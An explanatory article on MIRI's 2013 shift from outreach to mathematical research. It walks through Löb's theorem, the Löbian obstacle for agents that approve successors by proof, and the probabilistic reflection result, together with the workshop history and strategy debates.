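# MIRI's 2013 research workshops and its turn to the mathematics of self-trusting agents

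## Background: why a reasoning system cannot vouch for itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works to make the arrival of smarter-than-human machines go well for humanity. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years it put more effort into public outreach than into research. In early 2013 it changed its name, gave up most outreach and turned to mathematics. It held five research workshops that year, with 35 researchers taking part, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*.

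The mathematics concerned what the institute then called Friendly AI, an AI that improves itself while stably keeping humane goals. Many questions about such a system were too vague for a mathematician to work on. When MIRI (2013) explained its strategy that April, it gave the "Löbian obstacle" as an example of a question that was precise enough. The obstacle is named after the logician Martin Löb, who published the theorem behind it in 1955. A system that reasons by formal proof cannot prove the general claim that everything it proves is true, so it seems unable to approve a successor that reasons in the same way. The explanation requires some logic, most of it developed between 1931 and 1955.

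### Theories and proofs

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a set of axioms in that language and some rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof in the theory is a finite list of sentences, ending with the one to be proved, in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A clerk or a short computer program can check a proof line by line without interpreting the sentences, as long as there is a mechanical test for whether a sentence is an axiom.

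The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has the usual logical symbols and symbols for zero, addition, multiplication and the successor of x, which is the next number after x (written Sx). The lecture notes *Math 557 Oct 29* list six basic axioms. The first two are that zero is not the successor of any number and that numbers with the same successor are equal. The other four are equations, such as x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y), that give the rules for addition and multiplication. PA also has infinitely many axioms of induction, one for each property that a formula of the language can express: if 0 has the property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then every number has it.

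PA is about numbers and has no words for sentences or proofs. In 1931 Kurt Gödel got round this by assigning numbers to sentences and proofs. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses Gödel's scheme, in which the symbol 0 has the code 1 and the equals sign has the code 5. The string "0 = 0" then has the codes 1, 5, 1, and these become the exponents of the first three primes: 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Since a whole number factorises into primes in only one way, anyone can recover the string from the number. A proof is a list of sentences, and it gets a number in the same way, with the sentences' numbers as exponents. Nobody has to write these numbers down, though they are very large. A proof whose first line is "0 = 0" has a number divisible by 2²⁴³⁰, which has 732 digits.

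Checking a proof is now a calculation on numbers, and PA's language can express any calculation a computer can carry out. So there is a formula of arithmetic that holds of two numbers exactly when the first encodes a proof, from PA's axioms, of the sentence that the second encodes. Adding "there is a first number such that" to the front turns this into a formula for provability. Logicians write □φ for "φ is provable", where φ stands for any sentence. The notation is slightly misleading, because □φ is a statement about addition and multiplication that contains only the code number of φ, not φ itself.

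### Provable and true

A sentence of arithmetic is true if it holds of the ordinary whole numbers, which logicians call the standard model of PA. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and that sentence's negation. Every sound theory is consistent, but some consistent theories prove false sentences.

PA's axioms also hold of structures other than the ordinary numbers. Suppose we add to PA a new name, c, and the sentences "c is not 0", "c is not 1", "c is not 2" and so on forever. No contradiction follows, because a proof can use only finitely many of these sentences, and for any finite set of them some ordinary number can serve as c. Gödel had shown that a theory without contradictions always has a model, so some structure obeys every axiom of PA and yet contains an element different from every ordinary number. Logicians call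 such structures nonstandard models. Induction does not rule them out, because no formula of the language separates the ordinary numbers from the extra ones.

In nonstandard models of PA, a statement can be "provable" without being true. The formula □φ holds whenever there is a number with certain arithmetical properties. In a nonstandard model, that number may itself be nonstandard and encode a "proof" with infinitely many steps, as an explanation of Löb's theorem on the discussion site LessWrong points out. This is not a real proof, but □φ still holds in the model. PA can prove only what holds in all of its models, including the nonstandard ones.

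### Sentences about themselves

Once sentences have numbers, a sentence can refer to itself. The textbook first gives an example in English. The "diagonalization" of a predicate is the sentence formed by writing the predicate in quotation marks and then writing it again without them. For example, diagonalizing "is made of stone" gives a false sentence: "is made of stone" is made of stone. Diagonalizing "has an unprovable diagonalization" gives: "has an unprovable diagonalization" has an unprovable diagonalization. The diagonalization of the quoted predicate is this same sentence, so the sentence is true if and only if it is unprovable.

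In arithmetic, code numbers replace the quotation marks. For every formula A(x), the construction gives a sentence G such that PA proves G ↔ A(G), where ↔ means "if and only if" and A(G) is the formula applied to G's code number. This result is called the diagonal lemma, and all the theorems below depend on it.

Alfred Tarski's 1933 theorem states that no language this rich can define truth for its own sentences. Suppose a formula True(x) did define it. PA would at least have to prove True(φ) ↔ φ for each sentence φ, just as "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. But the diagonal lemma gives a sentence L for which PA proves L ↔ ¬True(L), where ¬ means "not". L is a formal version of the liar's "this sentence is false". Combined with True(L) ↔ L, this gives L ↔ ¬L, a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it has no such formula, and neither does any other consistent theory with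 enough arithmetic to state the problem.

That way out is not available for provability, because the formula for □ exists. The diagonal lemma, applied to "not provable", gives a sentence G with G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, the proof would have a code number that PA could check, so PA would also prove □G. But from G it would prove ¬□G. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. G is then true, because it is equivalent to the statement that PA does not prove it, and a sound PA will not prove ¬G either. This is the version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that assumes soundness.

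Gödel's second theorem follows from the fact that the argument that a consistent PA cannot prove G is simple enough to carry out within PA. If ⊥ stands for a fixed absurdity, such as "0 is not equal to 0", then ¬□⊥ states that PA is consistent, and PA proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□G ("if PA is consistent, G is unprovable"). If PA also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G and therefore G, which a consistent PA cannot do. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, and the same holds for any stronger theory whose axioms a machine can recognise.

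A theory's proof of its own consistency would be worthless as evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains that the theorem matters when one theory is used to certify another. A weaker theory cannot prove a stronger one consistent, because the stronger theory proves everything the weaker one does and would then prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove a weaker one consistent. For example, adding ¬□⊥ to PA as a new axiom gives a theory that trivially proves PA consistent but does not prove its own consistency. A further axiom gives a third theory that proves the second consistent, and the series continues through infinitely many stages without reaching a theory that proves its own consistency. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that anyone who sees that a given set of axioms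 is correct has an insight that those axioms do not yield.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel's sentence amounts to "this sentence is not provable". In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H for which PA proves H ↔ □H. Is H provable? At first sight nothing settles it, since H might be provable and true, or unprovable and false, with no conflict either way. Löb's answer came three years later, as Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, and it covered far more than Henkin's sentence:

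**If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.**

The same holds for any theory at least as strong as PA. The result is surprising because it seems that a decent theory should prove □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ") for every φ. Löb showed that PA proves this only when it also proves φ itself, in which case the implication follows trivially.

The proof needs three facts about the box:

- **P1.** If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. A real proof has an ordinary code number, which PA can check.
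- **P2.** PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ, one joins them and adds ψ as the last line.
- **P3.** PA proves □φ → □□φ. This is P1 turned into a theorem of PA itself, and its verification takes about a dozen tedious pages.

The idea of Löb's proof comes from Curry's paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then the Moon is made of cheese". Assume that S is true. Then what S states holds, and since S is true by assumption, the Moon is made of cheese. So if S is true, the Moon is made of cheese, which is exactly what S states. S is therefore true, and the Moon is made of cheese. The paradox cannot arise in arithmetic, because by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic means "true". Löb's proof uses the same argument with "provable" in place of "true".

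Assume, then, that PA proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". PA proves each of the following lines:

1. S ↔ (□S → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □S → □(□S → φ), from line 1 by P1 and P2. If S is provable, so is what S amounts to.
3. □S → (□□S → □φ), from line 2 by P2.
4. □S → □□S, by P3.
5. □S → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □S → φ, from line 5 and the assumption □φ → φ.
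7. S, because line 6 is the right-hand side of line 1.
8. □S, from line 7 by P1.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 6, to get from "φ is provable" to φ itself, which lets us prove S and then φ. Without the assumption, the argument ends at line 5, which shows only that φ is provable if S is. The same argument answers Henkin's question. PA proves H ↔ □H, and therefore □H → H, so PA proves H.

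Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is the absurdity ⊥. A sentence that implies an absurdity is false, so □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. If PA proves this statement, then by Löb's theorem it also proves ⊥, so it is inconsistent.

Löb also proved a version of the theorem inside PA: □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Adding this formula as an axiom to P2 and the ordinary rules for "if", "not" and the box gives a logic of provability called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL captures every principle about provability that PA can prove and that can be written with boxes and the simple connectives. A computer can decide whether a given formula belongs to GL, although no computer can decide in general what PA proves.

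If PA is sound, every instance of □φ → φ is still true. When φ is unprovable, the instance is true because its "if" part is false. But PA cannot prove every instance. For each φ that PA does not prove, some model of PA's axioms contains a nonstandard "proof" of φ even though φ is false in that model. A person thinking of the ordinary numbers would dismiss such a model, but the axioms do not exclude it.

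### An agent that acts only on proofs

PA's language cannot express the rule "whatever PA proves is true" as a single sentence, because by Tarski's theorem it has no formula that defines truth. The nearest substitute is the soundness schema, which contains the sentence □φ → φ ("if PA proves φ, then φ") for every sentence φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ. Adding the whole schema to PA as axioms gives a stronger theory with its own provability predicate, and that theory cannot prove the soundness schema for its new predicate. One can also write down a theory whose axioms include its own soundness schema, but by Löb's theorem it proves every sentence, including the contradiction ⊥.

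LessWrong's *Löb's theorem and computer programs* describes a program that checks the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in turn, and stops when it finds one that encodes a proof of a given sentence φ. For this program, □φ means "the search for a proof of φ eventually stops". Löb's theorem then means that PA proves "if the search stops, then φ" only when the search does stop.

An agent might reason in PA, extended with a description of its surroundings, and act only once it has a proof that the action is safe. Given a proof, it checks the lines, accepts the conclusion and acts. If this agent runs the gates of a dam, it might consider handing over to a faster copy of itself with the same axioms and the same rule. The copy will open the first gate if it proves φ₁, "opening gate 1 floods nobody", the second if it proves φ₂, and so on. The agent cannot predict which proofs the copy will find; if it could,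 it would have little reason to build the copy. It would like to argue that the copy opens a gate only after proving that this is safe, that whatever the copy proves is true, and that opening whichever gate the copy chooses will therefore flood nobody.

The middle step is the soundness schema. For gate 3 the agent needs □φ₃ → φ₃, and it can prove this only if it can prove φ₃, in which case it could open the gate itself. If the theory is sound, there is no proof that opening a dangerous gate is safe, so the copy will never open one. But the agent cannot prove this, because it would then also have a proof of □φ → φ for that gate and, by Löb's theorem, a proof of the false φ. The difficulty concerns only proofs that nobody has found yet, since the agent can check any finished proof the copy hands over.

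Arbital's *Löb's theorem*, an online introduction to the mathematics, describes PA as having "a problem of self-trust". A definition on LessWrong equates an agent's trust in its successors with a formal proof that their conclusions will be true, regardless of feeling or track record. An agent can trust only weaker theories in this sense. If its axioms are PA together with PA's soundness schema, it can approve a successor that reasons in PA alone. But that successor cannot approve another one that reasons in PA, and has to settle for something weaker still. A machine that rebuilt itself many times would, it seems, have to adopt a weaker theory each time.

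This is the informal version of the Löbian obstacle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff derived the obstacle in 2013 from an explicit model of an agent. The informal version leaves open whether an agent has to prove its successor's whole theory sound before it can reasonably build that successor.

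## Why the institute turned to mathematics, 2011 to April 2013

In 2011 the Singularity Institute published research on the risks of AI, taught short courses in clear thinking, and ran an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. The conference was the most visible of these. It attracted about 1,000 people a year and was beginning to make a profit, according to the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). The institute also had the website LessWrong, which over 100,000 people visited each month and which brought in supporters and money.

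That plan already put solving open problems in Friendly AI first among the institute's core strategies, and the institute hoped that another organisation would take over the rationality training. But its priorities for the next year were mostly outreach, fundraising, better management and the Summit, along with publications that would raise its credibility. It would run research workshops only if fundraising grew by $500,000.

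Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and later became executive director. In *Revisiting SI's 2011 Strategic Plan*, written in mid-2012, he recalled that the organisation had been "in pretty bad shape" when he came. Repairing it was slow and costly, and did not excite donors. They wanted Friendly AI research instead of more movement-building, a change Muehlhauser had been fighting for since his appointment. He still regarded solving the open problems as a long-term goal. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a post from June 2012, described the aim as a development team inside the institute. According to the post, such a team might not ultimately be the best route, but the recruiting and growth it required would be useful either way.

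The institute gave up its training work first, when the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) became a separate nonprofit. CFAR ran five workshops in 2012, and MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) listed its launch among the year's achievements. Giving up the Summit took longer. Singularity University, which taught business leaders about fast-moving technologies, had offered to buy the conference, and in mid-2012 the institute provisionally decided to cut its outreach if the sale went through. MIRI later explained that it would otherwise have kept running the conference. The 2013 strategy therefore partly confirmed a decision prompted by Singularity University's offer.

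Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase on 6 December 2012. It also acquired the Singularity Institute brand and the singularity.org domain, so the institute needed a new name. Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. Muehlhauser told supporters in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that the mission was "Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) reported that the winter fundraiser had raised another $230,000 for 2013. The media director, Michael Anissimov, left in January.

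MIRI announced its new name on 30 January 2013 (MIRI 2013). Researchers had told the institute that they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and had warned that an organisation's activities can change. The institute therefore chose a name as general as "Santa Fe Institute" or "Stanford AI Laboratory", which left open what research it would do.

### The April 2013 strategy

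On 13 April, after three months of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and move its research to what it called Friendly AI math. It doubted that more outreach would add much. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which had more prestige than MIRI, were also taking up outreach.

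The results for 2013 mostly supported this for direct appeals about AI. MIRI judged that its networking events had produced almost nothing, and it had no specific evidence that its talks at universities and technology companies had done more than keep it in touch with existing supporters. Indirect outreach worked better, and MIRI's research still depended on the audience that outreach had built. When Muehlhauser asked new donors and researchers how they had first come across the institute, the most common answer was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky was publishing online. MIRI continued to pay Yudkowsky's salary while he wrote new chapters.

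MIRI divided its research into three kinds. Expository research explains existing arguments clearly. Strategic research covers how AI is likely to develop and what people can do now to improve the outcome. Friendly AI research concerns the design of the AI system. MIRI planned little new exposition, because a long survey article and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* were on the way. Strategy would get a minority of the budget, though one staff researcher, Carl Shulman, was to spend nearly the whole year on it.

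MIRI divided Friendly AI research into "philosophy problems" and "math problems". A philosophy problem is too confusing for anyone to state precisely yet. MIRI's example was how to extrapolate human values, which roughly means working out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Math problems, such as the Löbian obstacle, have already been stated precisely. MIRI hoped that all philosophy problems would eventually become math problems, and pointed to cases where this had happened before.

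One was simplicity. In 1965 Andrey Kolmogorov defined the complexity of a string of symbols as the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros, but printing a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about as long as the record. Another was information. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory assigns −log₂ p bits to a message of probability p, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit and a message with a one-in-eight chance carries three.

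The third case is closer to MIRI's work. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Douglas Hofstadter argued that "superrational" players would cooperate, since each would know that the other reasons in the same way. Moshe Tennenholtz turned this into mathematics by letting the players submit computer programs that can read each other. If both submit the same program, which cooperates with exact copies of itself and betrays any other program, they cooperate. Neither player can then gain by switching programs, because the other's program would betray the new one. Tennenholtz called such a stable pair a program equilibrium.

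These examples are impressive, but they are a selection of successes. A definition can also succeed while leaving out much of what people meant by the word. Shannon's measure ignores what a message means, which does no harm in designing a telephone line, but a similar omission in a definition of human values could be disastrous. Muehlhauser acknowledged the difficulty in *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, in November 2013, where he wrote that people seem much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out" than at turning mathematics into engineering. He described the institute's formal work on self-modification as toy versions of two pieces of the problem, which were useful for gaining insight but did not solve either piece.

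### The reasons for choosing mathematics

MIRI argued first that good strategic research was hard to buy, because few people had the knowledge and analytic ability to do it and newcomers struggled to catch up when insiders had not written up most of their analysis. The institute's experience in 2013 gives this some support. Its strategic and expository work that year included 12 papers and book chapters (some of the chapters dated from earlier years), 23 analytical blog posts and 16 interviews with experts, but MIRI found that the work had changed its views only slightly. Muehlhauser guessed that it might take ten doctoral theses' worth of effort to get a "2:1 Bayesian update" on an important question, meaning evidence twice as likely under one answer as under the other. Such evidence would raise someone's confidence in an answer from 50% to 67%.

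The second reason was comparative advantage, since Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of Friendly AI, though few others were working on it. By MIRI's own account, its published Friendly AI research from 2000 to 2012 consisted of a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three "somewhat technical" papers. At the end of 2013 Yudkowsky was its only full-time researcher, alongside four operations staff. The strong researchers whom Muehlhauser approached often complained that the work was not formal or clear enough to follow without more effort than they wanted to spend. MIRI had thought about these questions for longer than others, but it had little practice presenting them as mathematics.

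The third argument was that mathematics attracts academic attention more easily. A strategic paper on AI risk rests on assumptions about the future that many academics reject. Someone with the right training can quickly understand a crisp mathematical problem and enjoy working on it without thinking that it matters to society. When MIRI (2013) told supporters about the change that April, it could already cite a comment from the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers, who had seen a draft of its first result within hours.

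The 2013 workshops introduced many researchers to MIRI's research problems, but MIRI reported less independent research afterwards than it had expected. Muehlhauser also concluded that people who treat the problems as ordinary mathematics can work on questions that look close to the important ones but are of no use for Friendly AI. If so, attracting mathematicians who do not share MIRI's concerns is less useful than the April argument implied.

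Muehlhauser gave further reasons that October in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He thought nobody else would do the technical work, and that some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to build the systems. He also said that technical problems attracted very able people, who might then think about strategy too; some workshop participants were joining a reading group on Bostrom's draft. Yudkowsky reasoned that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI should do it. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford researcher in the same conversation, doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

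### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, an independent researcher known for an original theory of decision-making, challenged the new priorities in an online exchange with Muehlhauser in 2013. Dai thought far too few talented people were working on strategy and saw no obvious danger in recruiting more, but recruiting people to Friendly AI research seemed dangerous to him. Its problems are closely tied to those of building any powerful AI, so a mathematician who came to work on safety might move on to making AI more capable, publish interesting papers and draw in others. If MIRI later decided that this was doing harm, it might not be able to get everyone to stop. Dai also feared that an AI with almost the right goals could be worse than one indifferent to people, since a small error in a humane goal might lead to a system that causes suffering.

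He rejected two of MIRI's reasons. The first was that useful strategic writing was hard to produce. He argued that he wrote it himself with little trouble and readers liked it, and that newcomers needed to catch up only with what was public, not with whatever Yudkowsky and Shulman knew privately. The second was that mathematics gains academic traction more easily, which he argued was no reason to favor it unless the attention did a comparable amount of good.

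Muehlhauser replied that MIRI had not neglected strategy. It paid Shulman and interviewed experts, and most of its publications were on the subject. He thought that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a few colleagues had already found the easy insights, including most of those in Dai's posts. He had tried many ways to get them to write their ideas down, and he said more pay would not have made them faster. He expected the technical work to produce strategic information too, such as how hard the problems were, what kind of researcher they needed, and which parts MIRI could hand to others or should keep secret. When asked what MIRI had learned from it so far, he said very little, because the work had only just begun.

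Both men thought it was bad that so much analysis existed only in a few people's heads. This supports Dai's side of the argument about cost, since strategic research was hard to buy partly because MIRI and its collaborators had not published what they knew. By February 2014 MIRI had moved closer to his view. It now considered writing up finished work more valuable, for the effort, than new strategic research, and it planned to publish descriptions of strategy projects that students could take on. Muehlhauser suggested that they talk in person about the danger of drawing people into work on AI's capabilities. Dai took part in the September workshop that year.

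### Workshops before hiring

Research institutes normally begin by hiring researchers, but MIRI said it might not, partly because money was short. It also wanted to learn cheaply how such research gets done before committing itself, and expected small workshops with varied formats and participants to teach it more than new staff would. The model was a November 2012 workshop at which four people spent a week on one problem. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, told its supporters that it had held the workshop mainly to find out whether the problem was tractable and how large a team should be. The four found a way for a system to have accurate beliefs about its own probabilities, and estimated that their results were worth one to three papers.

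MIRI expected later workshops to have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000 each. Four would cost about $20,000, less than a tenth of what the winter fundraiser had raised. Two years earlier, workshops had been on the list of things to do with an extra half a million dollars.

The workshops were only loosely controlled as experiments. Of the four held after April 2013 that year, only July's stayed within the planned size. MIRI admitted in December that it had made little progress on measuring its results or on systematic experiments, because improving its operations had taken so much of its executives' time. Muehlhauser had run the on-site logistics of some workshops himself. MIRI's view that July's workshop had produced less progress per day than April's was a judgement, and the two differed in size, length and subject. The workshops were more useful for recruiting, and MIRI expected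 to hire two of the 2013 participants in the first half of 2014.

The seven workshops, all of which belonged to a series on "Logic, Probability, and Reflection", were as follows.

| Dates | Place | Participants | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–18 November 2012 | Berkeley | 4 | Probabilistic reflection |
| 3–24 April 2013 | Berkeley | 12 | Several problems at once: probabilistic reflection, the Löbian obstacle, cooperation between programs |
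| 8–14 July 2013 | Berkeley | 8 | The Löbian obstacle; probabilities for mathematical statements |
| 7–13 September 2013 | Berkeley | 11 | Decision theory |
| 23–29 November 2013 | Oxford | 11 | Self-reflective agents; probabilistic logic; logical uncertainty |
| 14–20 December 2013 | Berkeley | 13 | The Löbian obstacle; logic and probability |
| 3–11 May 2014 | Berkeley | 9 | Various Friendly AI problems, with earlier participants only |

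MIRI's archive page, *Research Workshops*, mistakenly repeats the July workshop's title and eight participants under April. The advance announcement correctly lists twelve participants, the four from the November workshop and eight newcomers. MIRI planned for the newcomers to leave on 11 April and the original four to continue alone until the 24th, but five people stayed for the full three weeks.

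## A system that knows its own probabilities: November 2012 to March 2013

Paul Christiano, of the University of California, Berkeley, came to the November 2012 workshop with an idea for getting around Tarski's theorem, under which a language that contains arithmetic cannot define which of its own sentences are true. Christiano thought such a language might still be able to describe how probable they are. A day after the workshop was due to end, he, Yudkowsky and two Google employees, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, had a version that worked. In March 2013 they released a draft paper, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic".

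Logicians already had two standard responses to Tarski. One is to build a tower of languages, each defining truth for the one below it. The other is to leave some sentences, such as the liar, undefined, meaning neither true nor false. In a draft passage reproduced in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, the four complained that a language with undefined sentences cannot express that a sentence is undefined, and that nothing limits how many sentences end up that way. For anyone interested in self-reference, the undefined sentences include many ordinary and useful statements as well as paradoxes. A probability between 0 and 1 preserves more information than the label "undefined".

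### Probabilities that respect logic

Suppose that P assigns every sentence of a language a number from 0 to 1. The four called P coherent if there is a way to distribute a total weight of 1 over the models of the language so that P(φ) is always the weight of the models in which φ holds. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a reader's guide to the draft, gives three rules that are meant to capture the same thing:

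- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for any φ and ψ.
- Every tautology has probability 1.
- Every contradiction has probability 0.

Building a theory at random recovers a set of weights from the rules. The process goes through all the sentences of the language in some order. Whenever the theory so far leaves a sentence open, the process adds either the sentence, with the probability P gives it conditional on the earlier choices, or its negation. The finished theory is consistent and settles every sentence, so it has a model. It contains φ with probability P(φ), so the random process supplies the weights.

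Readers of the walkthrough noticed that the rules are not quite sufficient, because they do not force "p and q" to have the same probability as "q and p". Adding a rule that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities fixes this and makes the rule about contradictions unnecessary. If φ is a contradiction, both "φ and φ" and "φ and not φ" are equivalent to φ, so the first rule gives P(φ) = 2P(φ), which means P(φ) = 0.

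If a coherent assignment gives probability 1 to the axioms of a theory T, such as PA, it also gives probability 1 to all of T's theorems, including those that nobody has proved yet.

### Why the knowledge cannot be exact

To let the system reason about its own probabilities, the four added a symbol for P to the language. P(φ) is the probability the system assigns to φ, while P('φ'), with quotation marks, is an expression inside the language that applies the new symbol to φ's code number. Coherence alone does not make the two agree, so a coherent P could assign probability 1 both to φ and to the statement that P('φ') is 0.

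The obvious remedy is to demand exact self-knowledge: for every sentence φ and every fraction p, the system should be certain that P('φ') is below p if P(φ) is below p, and certain that it is not if it is not. This is impossible. For any p above 0 and no greater than 1, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that amounts to "my probability is below p":

G ↔ P('G') < p

If P(G) is below p, the system is certain that P('G') < p. But that statement is G, so P(G) = 1, which is not below p. If P(G) is at least p, the system is certain that G is false, so P(G) = 0, which is below p. Both cases lead to a contradiction, which is essentially the liar paradox again.

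The four therefore asked for something slightly weaker, which they called the reflection principle. For every sentence φ of the extended language and all fractions a and b:

**If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.**

Under probabilistic reflection, if P(φ) is 0.62, the system has to be certain that its probability for φ lies between 0.61 and 0.63, between 0.6199 and 0.6201, and so on to any precision. It does not have to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.62.

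The principle has a converse:

**If P(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.**

To derive it, suppose that P(φ) lies outside the range from a to b, for example below a. By the reflection principle, the system assigns probability 1 to P('φ') < a, and therefore probability 0 to a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b. The same argument works if P(φ) is above b. So if the system assigns any positive probability to a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. The two directions differ only in that one has < where the other has ≤.

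### The 30% sentence

Yudkowsky announced the draft on LessWrong in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, using the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The formal version is a sentence W such that W ↔ P('W') < 0.3.

If P(W) were below 0.3, the system would be certain of P('W') < 0.3 and hence of W, so P(W) would be 1. If P(W) were above 0.3, the system would be certain that W is false, so P(W) would be 0. P(W) must therefore be 0.3. Exact self-knowledge would rule out this value too, but the reflection principle allows it because it requires only that the system be certain of ranges such as 0.2999 < P('W') < 0.30001.

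Within those ranges the system is undecided. W is equivalent to P('W') < 0.3, so the system gives a probability of 0.3 to that inequality and 0.7 to P('W') being 0.3 or more. If the inequality holds, the system's probability for W is below 0.3 by less than 1/n for every ordinary number n. No two distinct ordinary numbers are that close, so the models in which W holds must be nonstandard, like the models of PA that contain extra numbers.

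A commenter on the announcement showed that the nonstandard numbers are unavoidable. Let Z be a sentence with Z ↔ P('Z') = 0. If P(Z) were above 0, the system would be certain that P('Z') is above 0, and therefore that Z is false, which would make P(Z) zero. So P(Z) = 0. The system is then certain that Z is false, and hence that P('Z') is not zero. But for each ordinary positive integer n, it is also certain that P('Z') is below 1/n. If T can prove that every positive number exceeds some 1/n, the system is certain that P('Z') exceeds 1/n for some n, even though it rules out each ordinary n. These beliefs are consistent because n may be nonstandard.

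### The existence proof

None of this shows that an assignment obeying the reflection principle exists. One could imagine that some cleverer sentence than W defeats every candidate.

The proof treats each assignment as a point in a space with infinitely many dimensions, one for each sentence of the extended language. Let A be the set of coherent assignments that give T's axioms probability 1. For each P in A, let f(P) be the set of assignments in A that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form a < P(φ) < b, once the number P(φ) is replaced by the symbol P('φ'). The aim is to find a P that belongs to its own f(P), because such a P gives probability 1 to all these statements about itself, as the reflection principle requires.

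Shizuo Kakutani proved a theorem in 1941 that gives such points. The draft needs a later extension of it to infinitely many dimensions. The conditions are as follows:

- A is convex, meaning that a mixture of two of its members, in any proportions, is also a member. An average of two coherent assignments is coherent.
- A is compact, which here means that every infinite sequence of its members has a subsequence that converges to a member.
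- Every f(P) is convex. If two assignments are certain of everything on P's list, so are all mixtures of them.
- No f(P) is empty. Take a model of T and interpret the new symbol as the function P itself. Every statement on P's list is then true, and an assignment that gives probability 1 to whatever holds in this model belongs to f(P).
- The graph of f is closed. That is, if the assignments P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on converge to P, the assignments Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on converge to Q, and each Qₙ belongs to f(Pₙ), then Q belongs to f(P).

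The last condition is why the inequalities are strict. Suppose a < P(φ) < b. Since the Pₙ converge to P, Pₙ(φ) also lies strictly between a and b for all large enough n. Each corresponding Qₙ then assigns probability 1 to a < P('φ') < b, and so does their limit Q. If the inequalities used ≤ instead, P(φ) could equal a while every Pₙ(φ) was slightly smaller than a, and this argument would fail.

The 30% sentence shows how the theorem works in one dimension. Let x be the value of P(W). If x is below 0.3, every member of f(P) gives W probability 1, and if x is above 0.3, every member gives it probability 0. When x is exactly 0.3, the members may give W any probability from 0 to 1. A graph of these values against x stays at 1 until x = 0.3, drops vertically to 0 and stays there. The diagonal line where the two values are equal must therefore cross the vertical part, at 0.3. Exact self-knowledge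 would leave a gap in the graph at 0.3, and the diagonal would pass through it without meeting the graph.

The theorem guarantees at least one solution, but there may be many. For a sentence H that amounts to "my probability is above one half", the reflection principle permits both P(H) = 1 and P(H) = 0, and the theorem favours neither. Löb's theorem settles the corresponding question about provability, since it implies that Henkin's sentence, which asserts its own provability, is provable. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014), written after a MIRI-affiliated workshop, began as an attempt to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem and so analyse sentences like H.

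### Objections and repairs

After the announcement, the mathematical physicist John Baez wrote about the draft twice, and over the following days commenters on LessWrong went through the proof line by line.

One of them, posting as tickli, noticed that the main theorem, Theorem 2, was trivial as stated. It applied the reflection principle only to sentences of the original language, which do not contain the symbol P, so an assignment using only the values 0 and 1 would satisfy it. Benya Fallenstein, a mathematician at the University of Vienna who would attend the April workshop, replied that the statement was missing a prime mark. The proof covered the extended language, where the claim is not trivial because the sentence "my probability is below 0.5" cannot have probability 0 or 1. The authors corrected the statement. Fallenstein also found a real restriction in the draft. T's axioms could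 not mention P, so PA's induction axioms, for example, would not apply to properties defined in terms of the system's own probabilities. Fallenstein sketched a more general version, which Christiano accepted.

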